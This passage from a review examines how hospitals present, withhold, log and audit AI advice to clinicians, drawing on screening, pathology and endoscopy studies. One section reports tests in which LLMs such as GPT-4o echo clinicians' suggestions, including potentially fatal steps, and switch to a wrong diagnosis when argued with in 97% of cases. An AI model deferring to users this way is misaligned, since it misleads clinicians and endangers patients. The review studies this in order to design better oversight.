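The software therefore showed reassurances before radiologists made their own judgment and warnings afterwards. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled about the same number of women for further tests (37.4 per 1,000 with the AI and 38.3 without it).

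Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, the software rated 3,959 mammograms highly suspicious. The alert appeared for the 2,233 that a radiologist had read as normal. Radiologists accepted it 1,077 times, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. That is one cancer for every 11 alerts, and 12% of all the cancers found in the AI group. (The other reader might have caught some of them anyway.)

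Radiologists accepted 48% of the alerts, whereas the veterinary radiologists in the clinician-first group changed only about 5% of the answers where they disagreed with their AI. An alert that marks one spot and requires a response is harder to skim than a page of flags. The alerts were also rare, appearing for fewer than 1% of the women, which may have made radiologists take them more seriously.

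PRAIM wasn't a randomized trial. Radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the software, and some used it for the scans tagged "normal" and switched to their old viewer for the rest. This left the AI group with fewer cancers to find. Before adjustment for this, the detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without, so much of the estimated benefit depends on the adjustment. A check with a placebo in place of the AI found no effect, which is reassuring.

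More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never become dangerous. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance. The study couldn't show how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were right, because that takes years of follow-up. It also couldn't separate the effect of the alerts from that of the "normal" tags.

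### Silence read as "normal"

Automation bias can lead people to miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, though the term is usually associated with accepting bad advice. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes a standard definition that calls such a miss an omission error. Any rule that hides recommendations creates more cases in which clinicians see no recommendation and have to guess why.

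In PRAIM, getting no message from the software meant different things at different stages of a reading. Radiologists in the AI group found about 16 cancers per 1,000 mammograms without a "normal" tag and about one per 7,700 with it, so a missing tag was a good reason to look harder. But if a radiologist then read an untagged scan as normal and no alert appeared, she could easily take this as agreement, when the software had rated the scan as neither clearly normal nor suspicious enough for an alert.

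Such agreement would mean little even if the AI gave an opinion on every scan. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* examined 46 cancers that appeared between screening rounds. On the earlier scans, an AI had marked the right place for 16 of them and the wrong place for 11. Many of the others were probably invisible at the time, but the women still had cancer.

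In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested how clinicians respond when an AI withholds some of its ratings. They gave 259 hospital clinicians cases of acute respiratory failure, as in their earlier trial, and an AI rated each of the three possible causes separately. For half of the clinicians, the software hid the wrong ratings and showed "the model defers to you" instead. These clinicians first had to confirm they understood that this message didn't mean the patient was free of the disease.

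The table covers treatment decisions about the conditions for which the software hid, or would have hidden, the AI's rating.

| | No AI | Wrong rating shown | Rating withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the wrong ratings got rid of the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. Clinicians may have taken "defers" to mean that the AI had found nothing, despite the instructions. Or the visible ratings for other diseases may have drawn their attention away from the disease whose rating was hidden. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used decision support software and by 2 points among those who had, though the two groups also differed in age and profession.

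This was close to a best case for suppression. The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide what to hide, so the software hid every wrong rating, and only about 11% of the ratings it hid were correct. Even so, clinicians were right 7 percentage points less often than with no AI, although that difference could be due to chance. The same loss on the 200 hidden recommendations in the earlier example would add 14 errors, which would outweigh the gain of two in the more favorable calculation.

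Telling people that the AI is withholding its answer can also help. In Bondi and colleagues' experiment, 198 volunteers judged photographs that the AI had found too uncertain to classify. They were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% when told that the AI had deferred. The researchers think people took the message as a sign that the photograph was difficult and concentrated harder. The volunteers answered only one question about each photograph, so they had no other AI predictions to distract them.

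A blank space on the screen is probably the worst choice, because it could mean that the AI found nothing, that it was unsure, or that it never ran. A hospital could show a different message for each case, but it would still need to test whether clinicians miss more disease when they see these messages.

### Auditors with the model's blind spots

A confidence rule can't catch an error that the model makes confidently. An auditor is meant to catch such errors, but it may have learned from the same data as the model. Brown and colleagues trained their auditors on the model's predictions for patients in the model's own training set, where its mistakes may differ from those it makes on new patients. The simplest auditor used only the model's prediction, the model's uncertainty and the clinician's decision. If a model confidently predicted pneumonia in every 80-year-old, this auditor could flag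 the wrong predictions only when the clinician disagreed with them.

The 60 errors that get past the auditor in the example are therefore unlikely to be a random sample. Many will be wrong recommendations that both models tend to rate as correct. Clinicians will have less reason than before to question them, because 92.5% of the recommendations they see are right.

Clinicians can also struggle with the cases that the AI gets wrong. Without seeing the AI's predictions, Bondi and colleagues' volunteers correctly classified 66.3% of the photographs that the AI got right but only 50.5% of those it got wrong, no better than chance. Hiding a wrong answer stops it from misleading people but doesn't tell them the right one. In a hospital, the cases where an auditor hides the AI's recommendation may be the ones that most need another test or a senior colleague.

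The auditor can also go out of date. If a hospital buys new scanners or starts to see different patients, the model may make kinds of error that are new to the auditor. Brown and colleagues warn that clinicians who have learned to trust whatever appears on the screen would accept these errors more readily.

To reduce the overlap, a hospital could train the auditor on cases the model has never seen and give it information the model lacks, such as earlier scans. The hospital should also ask the vendor what share of the model's most confident errors the auditor catches, because the accuracy of the visible recommendations can look excellent even if the auditor catches almost none of them. To check this after installation, the hospital needs to log both the hidden and the visible outputs.

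## Who sees what: private and shared advice

Two radiologists read a mammogram because one may see what the other misses. A tumor board brings together even more opinions, from the surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and pathologists who plan a cancer patient's treatment. A hospital that adds an AI has to decide which of these clinicians see its recommendation, because if they all see the same wrong answer, they may all repeat it.

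Advice is private when only one of the decision-makers sees it, and shared when all of them do. So two radiologists who consult the same AI in separate offices receive shared advice. In the German screening study, the software's "normal" tag was shared advice whenever both readers of a mammogram used it.

Advice researchers seldom need the terms "private" and "shared", because most of their experiments have a single judge. Related fields use them in several ways. In research on group discussion, "shared information" is what every member knows, and Collins notes in *Group deliberation* that it has a disproportionate effect on the group. Economists call information private if only one person has it. But Carrier Management (2018) describes an argument by Ronan Gradwohl and Timothy Feddersen of Northwestern University that advisory committees should work "in private", where outsiders can't watch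 them deliberate. They think advisers are more candid that way. A tumor board could be private in this sense even if every member saw the same AI recommendation.

### Three readers and one AI

Suppose three radiologists each classify 80% of scans correctly, their errors are unrelated, and the majority decides. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.8^3 + 3\times 0.8^2\times 0.2 = 0.896$$

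Now suppose all three see the answer of an AI that is also right 80% of the time, and in 40% of cases they simply follow it. In those cases, their three votes amount to one opinion, so the majority is right only 80% of the time. Overall, its accuracy falls to

$$0.4\times 0.8 + 0.6\times 0.896 = 0.858$$

Each radiologist is still right 80% of the time, so a hospital that tested them one by one would find nothing wrong. With the AI, all three give the same answer in 71% of cases, up from 52% without it, but their unanimous answers are wrong about 12% of the time, up from 1.5%.

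If only one radiologist sees the AI's answer, her vote remains independent of her colleagues' votes, as long as the AI's errors are unrelated to theirs. The table gives the majority's accuracy and, in parentheses, the share of all cases in which all three radiologists give the same wrong answer. Whoever sees the AI's answer follows it in 40% of cases.

| AI's accuracy | Nobody sees its answer | One reader sees it | All three see it |
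|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 89.6% (0.8%) | 89.6% (0.8%) | 85.8% (8.5%) |
| 90% | 89.6% (0.8%) | 90.9% (0.6%) | 89.8% (4.5%) |
| 98% | 89.6% (0.8%) | 91.9% (0.5%) | 93.0% (1.3%) |

Private advice is better than shared advice until the AI is right about 94% of the time. The hybrid confirmation tree has the same threshold when clinicians are right 80% of the time, because in both designs two people can outvote the AI. Above that threshold, it is better if they can't. But even when the AI is right 98% of the time, showing its answer to all three readers makes unanimous errors more common.

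In breast screening, shared errors also bypass arbitration, because an arbiter sees only the mammograms on which the two readers disagree. If each reader independently misses 20 of 100 cancers, about 4 are missed by both. If both follow an AI that catches 80 of the 100, and do so in the same 40% of cases, about 10 are missed by both.

Real readers' errors overlap even without an AI, so the readers have less independence to lose. They also don't follow an AI at random, and readers who followed it mostly when it was right would do better than the table suggests.

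### Why agreement is convincing

People seem to be bad at noticing when several opinions have a common source. In *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision* (2009), Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky had people estimate the calories in foods, read three advisors' opinions and revise their estimates. Participants could earn a bonus for accuracy and, according to Overcoming Bias' *Echo Chamber Confidence*, bet on their answers. They were more accurate when the advisors' opinions were independent, but more confident when the opinions were interdependent and so tended to agree.

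Yaniv and colleagues think people pay attention to whether opinions agree and neglect how they came about. Independent opinions often conflict, which makes them look unreliable, but their errors can cancel out only if the opinions differ.

In four experiments, *The Illusion of Consensus* found that people were equally confident in a conclusion whether it rested on several independent primary sources or on a false consensus based on a single source. Similarly, a surgeon who hears the same diagnosis from two radiologists may count it as two opinions even if both adopted the AI's. Radiologists could state in their reports whether they saw the AI's answer before reaching a conclusion.

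### Groups that receive advice

*The cost of collaboration* (Minson and Mueller, 2012), a study of 252 people, found that pairs who made estimates together gave another pair's estimates less weight than individuals gave another individual's. Working together made people more confident in their judgments, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Collaboration Can Breed Overconfidence*. Because the pairs took less advice, they lost any advantage they had started with.

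A pair can be right to give advice less weight than an individual would. If everyone is equally accurate and their errors are independent, an individual should give one advisor half the weight, but a pair should give the advisor only a third. Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2019), in *Why dyads heed advice less than individuals do*, tested whether pairs reason this way in three studies with 303 pairs and 194 individuals. The participants, all students, estimated quantities such as the percentage of households that own pets. Individuals gave advice an average weight of 0.29 to 0.36, depending on the study, and pairs gave it 0.18 to 0.23. Pairs therefore gave advice about two thirds as much weight as individuals did, which is the ratio expected when errors are independent.

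However, the pairs did this even when their opinions weren't independent. Some pairs started talking right away, so the first number anyone mentioned could anchor both members. In two of the studies, other pairs wrote down separate estimates before they talked. Across all three studies, the average error on percentage questions was 16.2 points for individuals, 15.3 for pairs who talked right away and 14.2 for pairs who estimated separately first. Both kinds of pair gave similar weight to advice, although those who talked right away had more to gain from it.

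Schultze and colleagues suggest a formula for the weight that a group of $N$ people will give a single advisor, based on the weight $w_1$ that individuals give the same advice:

$$w_N = \frac{1}{N+1}\times\frac{w_1}{0.5}$$

If each member alone would give an AI's estimate the usual weight of 0.39, the formula predicts that a tumor board of five would give it 0.13. Suppose each member's risk estimate is typically off by 10 points and the AI's by 6, and the AI's errors are unrelated to theirs. If the members' errors are also independent of each other, the average of their estimates is typically off by about 4.5 points, and the best weight for the AI is 0.36. If they have all adopted the first speaker's estimate, that estimate is typically off by 10 points, and the best weight is 0.74. The formula predicts 0.13 in both cases, though the evidence for it so far comes only from pairs.

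*Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) found the opposite tendency in groups that received an AI's advice. Online workers predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years, and from the start they could see the prediction of COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment algorithm. Ninety-three people worked alone, and 92 groups of two or three discussed each case in a chatroom until they agreed.

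| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 60% | 73% |
| Matched when the AI was right | 63% | 76% |
| Matched when the AI was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Correct answers | 55.3% | 57.8% |

The difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance. COMPAS was right about only 57% of the defendants in the pool, so following it more often improved accuracy little. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, the same shifts would make groups about 10 points more accurate than individuals. Shared advice can therefore make a group more accurate even though it makes the group's agreement with the AI less informative.

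Majority voting explains little of the extra reliance on wrong predictions. If three people each had a 53% chance of siding with the AI when it was wrong, a majority would side with it about 54.5% of the time, well short of 68%. In the chat logs, some groups opened their discussion with the AI's prediction and some used it to break a deadlock ("should we go with the machine?"), either of which may have increased their reliance. Chiang and colleagues also found that groups whose members had judged earlier cases differently relied on the AI less, but they weren't clearly more accurate.

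Groups were more confident than individuals mainly when they had correctly overruled the AI (4.09 compared with 3.81 on a five-point scale). *The Role of Expert Advice Formation Individual and Group Decision Making*, an experiment with 767 people, found no significant difference in confidence between groups and individuals who received expert advice. The decision-makers agreed with each other more when the advice was more precise, so an AI that displays "12%" might produce more agreement than one that displays "low risk".

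The timing of the advice may explain why the student pairs neglected it while the groups with COMPAS followed it readily. The pairs had settled on a joint estimate before they saw any advice, and the groups had not. The tasks and the advisors also differed, so this is only a guess. If it is right, a tumor board that agrees on a plan before it sees the AI's may dismiss good advice, and one that starts with the AI's plan may adopt bad advice. Members could instead write down their own views and then see the AI's plan before they start talking, but neither experiment tested this.

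### Second readers who know the first opinion

Hospitals have long had to decide whether to hide one clinician's opinion from another. A second reader is "blinded" if she can't see the first reader's conclusion. Blinding prevents her from simply copying the first reader, which matters because a second reader is useful mainly when she notices something new. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 screening mammograms. The first readers recalled 2,928 women and found 616 cancers. The blinded second readers recalled 612 more women and found another 82 cancers.

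Researchers in England compared blinded and unblinded second readers using the records of 1.1 million women screened at 43 centers. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman, blinded second readers disagreed 38.6% of the time and unblinded ones 33.0%. When the first reader saw nothing suspicious, the two groups disagreed at almost the same rate.

Unblinded second readers copied some of the first reader's recalls, which kept those cases from going to arbitration, where a third reader or a panel might have cleared the woman. After arbitration, centers recalled 3.96% of women when the second reader was blinded and 4.16% when the second reader was not. Among the women recalled, 22.1% had cancer in the blinded group and 20.6% in the unblinded group. The number of cancers found was about the same in both groups.

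Blinding may not explain all of these differences. First readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blinded, although they never saw the second reader's opinion in either case. Centers that used blinding may have had more experienced readers or different patients.

The effect of blinding also depends on what happens when readers disagree. In a Dutch study, a woman was recalled if either reader wanted it, with no arbitration. Blinding raised the share of cancers detected from 76% to 83%, but it also raised the recall rate from 2.9% to 3.3% and led to more biopsies of harmless growths. Independent readers disagree more, so they send more women for tests under the Dutch rule and more mammograms to an arbiter under the English one. A hospital that hides an AI's answer from one of its readers should also expect more disagreement and plan for the extra work.

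*Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (2022) tested blinding in a randomized trial. In it, 149 specialists in skin pathology examined slides of moles and melanomas, then examined them again at least a year later. The second time, they saw a colleague's diagnosis for some of the slides, always more or less severe than their own first diagnosis. For the others, they learned that no earlier diagnosis was available. These slides gave the researchers the comparison that the study of pathologists and tumor cells lacked.

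Compared with specialists who saw no earlier diagnosis, those who saw a more severe one were 1.52 times as likely to make their own more severe, and those who saw a milder one were 1.38 times as likely to make theirs milder. The pattern was similar among specialists who had said that earlier diagnoses did not influence them at all. Some gave up correct diagnoses. Most specialists prefer to see the earlier opinion, but the researchers recommend blinding "if the goal is to obtain an independent diagnostic opinion" (quoted in Medical Xpress, 2022).

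That condition is important because independence and accuracy are different goals. *Histopathological diagnosis of cutaneous melanocytic lesions* (Kerr, Longton and colleagues, 2022) compared the two ways of getting second opinions on 100 skin biopsies. Three specialists diagnosed each biopsy, either separately or in a sequence where each saw the earlier diagnoses. The final diagnosis was the majority's, or the middle one if all three differed.

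| | One specialist | Three, blinded | Three, in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 65.3% | 69.2% | 69.9% |
| All three agreed | – | 49.9% | 59.8% |
| All three agreed, among wrong final diagnoses | – | 19.0% | 29.9% |

Seeing the earlier opinions did not reduce accuracy, but it made unanimity less informative. These figures imply that unanimous diagnoses were wrong about 12% of the time with blinding and 15% without it. The third specialists were also more confident when they agreed with both colleagues. One biopsy was an invasive melanoma in the most serious category. Specialists working in sequence rated it too mild in 7 of 16 sets of readings, and in two of those sets all three chose the same milder category.

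There are good reasons to let a second reader see the first opinion. Kerr and colleagues point out that a blinded reader can't consider what her colleague noticed, which she might have overlooked. In the Dutch program, unblinded readers also spared some healthy women a recall or a biopsy. A patient with a difficult tumor may be better off if two specialists discuss it than if they report separately.

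Kerr and colleagues suggest that the second specialist should first make a blinded diagnosis, and that the two should talk only if they disagree. Most of the specialists in the study said they already look at the slides before reading the earlier opinion. The suggested procedure is the clinician-first order with a colleague in place of the AI, and it keeps a record of two independent opinions even if one specialist later changes her mind.

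### Showing the clinician's opinion to the AI

The AI can be the unblinded second reader, which sees the clinician's opinion before giving its own. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* tested 21 model configurations using 61 published case records and simulated clinicians. Wrong suggestions made the models less accurate, but good suggestions helped much more than wrong ones hurt. When the clinician's list of possible diagnoses included the correct one, the models were on average 20.4 percentage points more likely to include it in theirs. All 21 configurations improved, by 9.2 to 44.2 points.

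Some of this improvement is copying. A model that repeats the clinician's whole list will include the correct diagnosis whenever she does, without having helped her. The models named at least three of an expert's diagnoses in 66% of runs before seeing the expert's list and in 94% afterward, even though they were instructed to analyze the case themselves.

The models also repeated dangerous suggestions. The researchers had the simulated clinician propose next steps that someone who had missed the diagnosis might plausibly take, and expert clinicians rated the possible harm. In 20 runs per case, GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal steps at least once, while Gemini 3 Pro with a high level of reasoning repeated 11%. Keeping only the steps that a model repeated in more than half of its runs cut the average share of potentially fatal steps repeated from 32% to 5% and kept 73% of the helpful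 steps.

The most worrying results for an AI meant to check the clinician come from tests in which the clinician argued with the model. The researchers had the clinician argue for the correct diagnosis when the model was wrong, and for a plausible wrong diagnosis when the model was right.

| Model | Switched to the correct diagnosis | Switched to the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
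| GPT-5 with reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% |

When a clinician disagrees with GPT-4o, it switches to her answer nearly every time, so she learns almost nothing from the switch about whether she is right. GPT-5 with reasoning is about four times as likely to switch when she is right as when she is wrong, so its switching is evidence that she is right. But it also keeps its own answer after most of her valid corrections. Newer models have replaced both, and a hospital would have to run this kind of test on the model it uses.

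For easily swayed models, the researchers recommend a "model-first" workflow, in which the AI's answer is saved before the clinician enters hers. This lets her use the AI both as an independent check and to discuss the case. Before the answer is saved, she would still give the AI facts it lacks, such as what she felt when she examined the patient's abdomen, but not her conclusion. Afterward, she can argue with it as much as she likes. Only the saved answer should count as a second opinion, and an auditor measuring how often the AI catches clinicians' errors should ignore its later responses.

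Two clinicians who consult the same chatbot about the same patient could be misled in two ways. If the chatbot is easily swayed by what users suggest, it may tell one that the patient has pneumonia and the other that he has heart failure, and both will feel supported. A chatbot that rarely changes its answer may give both the same wrong one, and they will agree because they received the same advice.

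## What withholding reveals and conceals about errors

Suppose a radiologist reports a chest scan as normal, and a year later the patient has lung cancer. The hospital had run an AI on the scan. The AI may have missed the tumor too, or it may have marked the tumor and she dismissed the mark. Or she may have suspected a tumor at first and changed her mind when the AI rated the scan normal. The hospital would need a better AI in the first case, more attention to its warnings in the second and less trust in it in the third. If the hospital kept only her signed report, it can't tell which of these happened.

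A clinician with the final say can therefore oversee an AI only if she notices when an output is wrong and is able to reject it. The hospital also needs a record that lets someone find the failure afterwards.

### Hidden outputs and missing outputs

A clinician who sees no recommendation can't tell whether the software is hiding one or never produced one. Her patient gets the same care either way, but only a stored output can show later whether the AI would have caught something she missed.

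| Design | Who can reject a wrong output | What a full record can show |
|---|---|---|
| AI-first order | The clinician, if she notices it | The AI's answer and her final one, but not what she would have decided alone |
| Clinician-first order | The clinician, if she notices it | Her first answer, the AI's answer and her final one |
| Selective withholding | The clinician, for the outputs she sees | The AI's answer in every case, if the software also stores the hidden ones |
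| Full withholding with independent combination | A tiebreaker, or nobody if a fixed rule decides | Two separate judgments and how the hospital combined them |
| Full withholding, output stored | Nobody needs to, because it affects no one | Two separate judgments |
| AI switched off | There is nothing to reject | The clinician's judgment only |
| Private advice | The reader who sees it | Which opinions the AI could have influenced, if the hospital records who saw its answer |

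The main weakness of hiding an AI's recommendation is that a fixed rule may act on the AI's errors before anyone notices them. In the hybrid confirmation tree, a tiebreaker can outvote a wrong answer from the AI without seeing it. But if a screening program recalls every woman the AI flags, and a new scanner produces shadows that the AI mistakes for tumors, the false alarms will continue until someone reads the log.

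A useful log records the AI's answer, the clinician's answers and the time of each, so that an auditor can check that the clinician made the first judgment before seeing the AI's answer. It also records the software version, because an update can change the kinds of mistakes an AI makes. The outcome has to be added later, sometimes after years.

Reports from clinicians can't replace this. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* recommends ways for endoscopists to report errors, such as a polyp the AI missed, without adding much to their work. That would help with the errors they notice, but an endoscopist who has accepted a wrong answer doesn't know she has anything to report.

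### What a first judgment adds

Two clinicians each judge 1,000 cases before seeing the AI's answers, and each is right in 750 of them. They then see the AI's answers and may revise.

| | First clinician | Second clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Correct first judgments | 750 | 750 |
| Errors corrected | 60 | 150 |
| Right answers abandoned | 10 | 100 |
| Correct final judgments | 800 | 800 |

Both clinicians finish with 800 correct answers, so an audit of their final answers would find no difference. Their initial judgments show that one rarely changes her mind and is usually right when she does, while the other gives up 100 correct answers. The first could gain most by reconsidering more of her 250 initial errors, and the second needs help recognizing when the AI is wrong.

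The difference matters more if the AI gets worse. Suppose an update doubles the number of right answers that each clinician abandons and leaves their corrections unchanged. The first clinician's correct answers fall from 800 to 790, and the second's fall from 800 to 700.

The 100 abandoned answers are also worth studying individually, because hiding the AI's answer would have helped in those cases. The cases may share a feature, such as a type of patient or scanner, and a hospital could use them to train an auditor for selective withholding. Such cases also occur in the AI-first order, but nobody can identify them.

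All this depends on knowing the right answers. If the hospital treats the final report as the truth, every switch to the AI's answer will look like a correction, and the second clinician will seem to have corrected 250 errors and abandoned no correct answers. The audit needs evidence unaffected by the AI, such as a biopsy or several years of follow-up.

An audit also needs enough cases. A radiologist who reads 5,000 screening mammograms a year will see only about 30 cancers, and she will change her mind about very few of those. An audit could pool many readers to learn whether the AI's advice does more good than harm, but it would take years to judge one radiologist fairly. Token first answers would make the results misleading however many cases there were, since a clinician who always enters "normal" first will appear to learn a great deal from the AI.

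### Silent running

Before a hospital shows an AI's output to anyone, it can run the AI on live cases and hide the answers from the clinicians treating the patients. This is called silent running, or a silent trial. The AI gets the same scans and records as the clinicians and stores its answers. Once the outcomes are known, the hospital can measure the AI's errors and compare them with the clinicians' errors, which the AI can't have influenced. The hospital needs these figures to work out how much weight the AI's advice deserves.

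The Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto ran a silent trial of a model that predicted which infants with swollen kidneys had an obstruction. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues reported in 2022 that the model's area under the ROC curve fell from 0.90 in earlier testing to 0.50 in the silent trial, no better than guessing. The mix of infants' ages, the mix of left and right kidneys affected and the image format all differed from the earlier data. After the researchers dealt with these differences, the figure rose to between 0.85 and 0.91 on two more sets of silent cases. The clinicians never saw the faulty predictions, so no infant's treatment depended on them.

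A silent trial tests the AI but not how clinicians respond to it. The 227 radiologists who gained nothing on average from a better AI would have looked like ideal users in a silent trial, because their unaided errors left plenty of room for improvement. A hospital still has to test what happens when clinicians see the output.

A silent trial has to last longer when the AI is more accurate, because there are fewer errors to observe. If an AI is wrong in 2% of cases, 1,000 cases will contain about 20 errors, enough for a rough estimate of the error rate. If it is wrong in 0.2% of cases, the same trial will contain about two errors, and there is a 14% chance that it will contain none. But withholding an AI's answers also harms patients most when the AI is very accurate.

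The main ethical problem is that, during a silent trial, the AI may mark a tumor that the radiologist has missed. The hospital then has information that could save the patient's life but, under its own procedure, withholds it from her doctor.

The usual justification for hiding an AI's warnings is that nobody yet knows whether they are worth acting on. In the German screening study, radiologists found one cancer for every 11 alerts. If a silent AI with the same record flagged 100 mammograms that radiologists had read as normal, about nine of the women would have cancer and 91 would not. Showing untested warnings could also do harm. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* reports that AI for detecting polyps increases the removal of harmless ones by roughly 11% to 39%. But this justification weakens as evidence accumulates, and a hospital would struggle to defend hiding the warnings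 of software that had already found hundreds of cancers elsewhere.

Measuring errors and protecting patients conflict less than they seem to. Once the radiologist has recorded her reading, a colleague can review the cases in which the AI disagreed and contact the patient's doctor if a warning seems right. This doesn't affect the audit, because both judgments are already on file. In the breast-screening program, senior readers similarly reviewed AI-flagged mammograms after the ordinary readers had cleared them. Such reviews take up senior readers' time, and they help patients only if they happen soon enough to affect treatment. A hospital that stores the AI's outputs and opens them a year later gets the same measurements but leaves patients with missed tumors untreated.

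### When a patient sues

A stored output may also become evidence in court. In an experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, American adults read about a patient who had sued a radiologist for missing a brain bleed or a lung cancer. They were more likely to side with the patient if an AI had detected the abnormality than if the AI had missed it too. Participants read short descriptions and didn't deliberate as jurors would, so the experiment shows how people may react to an ignored warning and not how courts have ruled.

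Clinicians may anticipate this reaction. In *Science Media Centre's expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Allan Tucker, a computer scientist at Brunel University, asks readers to imagine an expert who has made a mistake and must defend overruling an AI. Agreeing with the AI could seem less risky. If clinicians think this way, the threat of a lawsuit makes their agreement weaker evidence that the AI is right.

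The clinician-first order leaves the most detailed record, which could help or hurt the clinician. It could show that she examined the scan carefully and had reasons for keeping her answer, or that she recognized the cancer and then changed her answer because the AI disagreed.

If a hospital withholds an AI's warning entirely, a patient's lawyer would probably blame the hospital rather than the radiologist, who never saw the warning. The hospital could avoid creating evidence against itself by not storing hidden outputs, but then it couldn't find the AI's errors or its own. Missing records can also carry a legal risk. Under the EU's 2024 product liability directive, which covers software, courts presume that a product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to. That rule is aimed at manufacturers and similar businesses, and negligence claims against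 doctors usually fall under national law.

### Learning to read scans with an AI

A clinician who can't read a scan well on her own has little chance of noticing that an AI has misread it. How often she works with the AI, and at what stage of her training, may therefore affect how well she can oversee it.

*Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two field experiments at a large teaching hospital in China. The 576 participants were medical trainees who were new to reading scans. They attended a one-hour lecture on lung disease and a 25-minute workshop on ten real cases, then classified 30 chest CT scans as benign or malignant. Surgery had confirmed the malignant nodules, and the benign ones hadn't changed in three years. The AI classified 25 of the 30 scans correctly.

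In the first experiment, 336 trainees had the AI's help in the workshop, in the practice phase (when they classified the scans), in both or in neither. The AI outlined the nodule, gave the probability that it was malignant and listed seven measured features, such as its size and volume. He and colleagues also calculated how accurate every possible group of three trainees would have been by majority vote, and how accurate those groups would have been if their members' errors were unrelated.

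| AI's help | One trainee | Majority of three | Majority of three with unrelated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% |
| Workshop only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% |
| Practice only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% |
| Both | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% |

Trainees who had seen the AI's output only in the workshop were 3.2 points more accurate, working alone, than those who had never seen it, so they learned something from it that lasted at least until the test. They also shared fewer errors, as people who make fewer errors usually do. But the errors they did share lowered the accuracy of their majority votes slightly more, by 6.4 points compared with 5.1 for trainees who never had the AI. If a hospital trains all its readers with the same AI, a second opinion may be less useful than it seems, even if both readers work without the AI from then on.

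Having the AI during practice had the opposite effect, reducing the loss from shared errors to about 2 points. Trainees without the AI already tended to misread the same scans, and those with it rejected about two thirds of its wrong answers, so seeing the same advice didn't lead them all to repeat its mistakes.

Trainees who had the AI only during practice were more accurate overall than those without it, but they found only 70.6% of the cancers, compared with 78.9%. Their overall accuracy was higher because they raised far fewer false alarms. An overseer who tracked only the share of correct answers would have recorded an improvement without seeing that these trainees missed more cancers.

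He and colleagues conclude that seeing the AI in the workshop helped trainees judge when to follow it later, but their results support this only for cases where the AI was correct. Trainees who had the AI in both phases overrode 16% of its correct answers, compared with 23% for those who had it only in practice. The two groups rejected its wrong answers about equally often (66% and 67%).

The researchers did find a difference in how often trainees rejected the AI's errors when they counted the AI as calling a scan malignant only if it gave a probability of malignancy of at least 95%. That definition is misleading. The sample sizes imply that it raises the number of AI errors from five to 13, and that at least eight of these were malignant scans to which the AI gave a probability between 50% and 95%. A trainee who called such a scan malignant was counted as rejecting the AI's error, even though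 she agreed with the probability it showed her.

The second experiment used 240 new participants, all trainees, and removed the AI partway through. The comparison covers the last 15 scans, which everyone read without help.

| AI's help beforehand | One trainee | Majority of three | Cost of shared errors (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 82.1% | 5.2 |
| Workshop only, without the measured features | 82.4% | 86.1% | 5.8 |
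| First 15 scans | 87.7% | 93.2% | 2.6 |

Using the AI on the first 15 scans made trainees better at reading the next 15 without it. A hospital that hid the AI from trainees to protect their skills might therefore deprive them of a useful way to learn. But these trainees could always see the scan itself, and the best performers won a cash prize, so they had reason to think about each case. They also read the unaided scans right after the assisted ones. The experiment doesn't show how they would have done after a year of routine work with the AI.

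### Experienced endoscopists without the AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines 19 endoscopists in ordinary practice, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Four Polish centers introduced an AI for detecting polyps in late 2021, as part of a trial that switched it on or off according to the date. The paper compares colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before it arrived with those done on AI-free days in the three months after.

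Before the AI arrived, clinicians found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). Afterwards, on days without the AI, they found one in 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). On days with the AI, the rate was 25.3%.

Detection with the AI was about 3 points lower than in the months before it arrived, although that difference could be due to chance. Someone who looked only at the months after it arrived would conclude that the AI raised detection by about 3 points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomized trials may have exaggerated the AI's benefit in this way, because the doctors in the comparison group had grown used to having it.

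The drop in detection has other possible explanations. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on 1 January 2022, which freed the centers to take more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London told the Science Media Centre that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. Osmani also questioned whether doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose their skill in three months; they may only have changed their habits.

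The drop in detection also varied between groups. It was 15.1 points among the five female endoscopists and 2.9 among the 14 men. It was largest at the centers that had started with the highest rates, so part of it could be a return to normal after an unusually good period. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed, so most of the missed growths may have been less dangerous.

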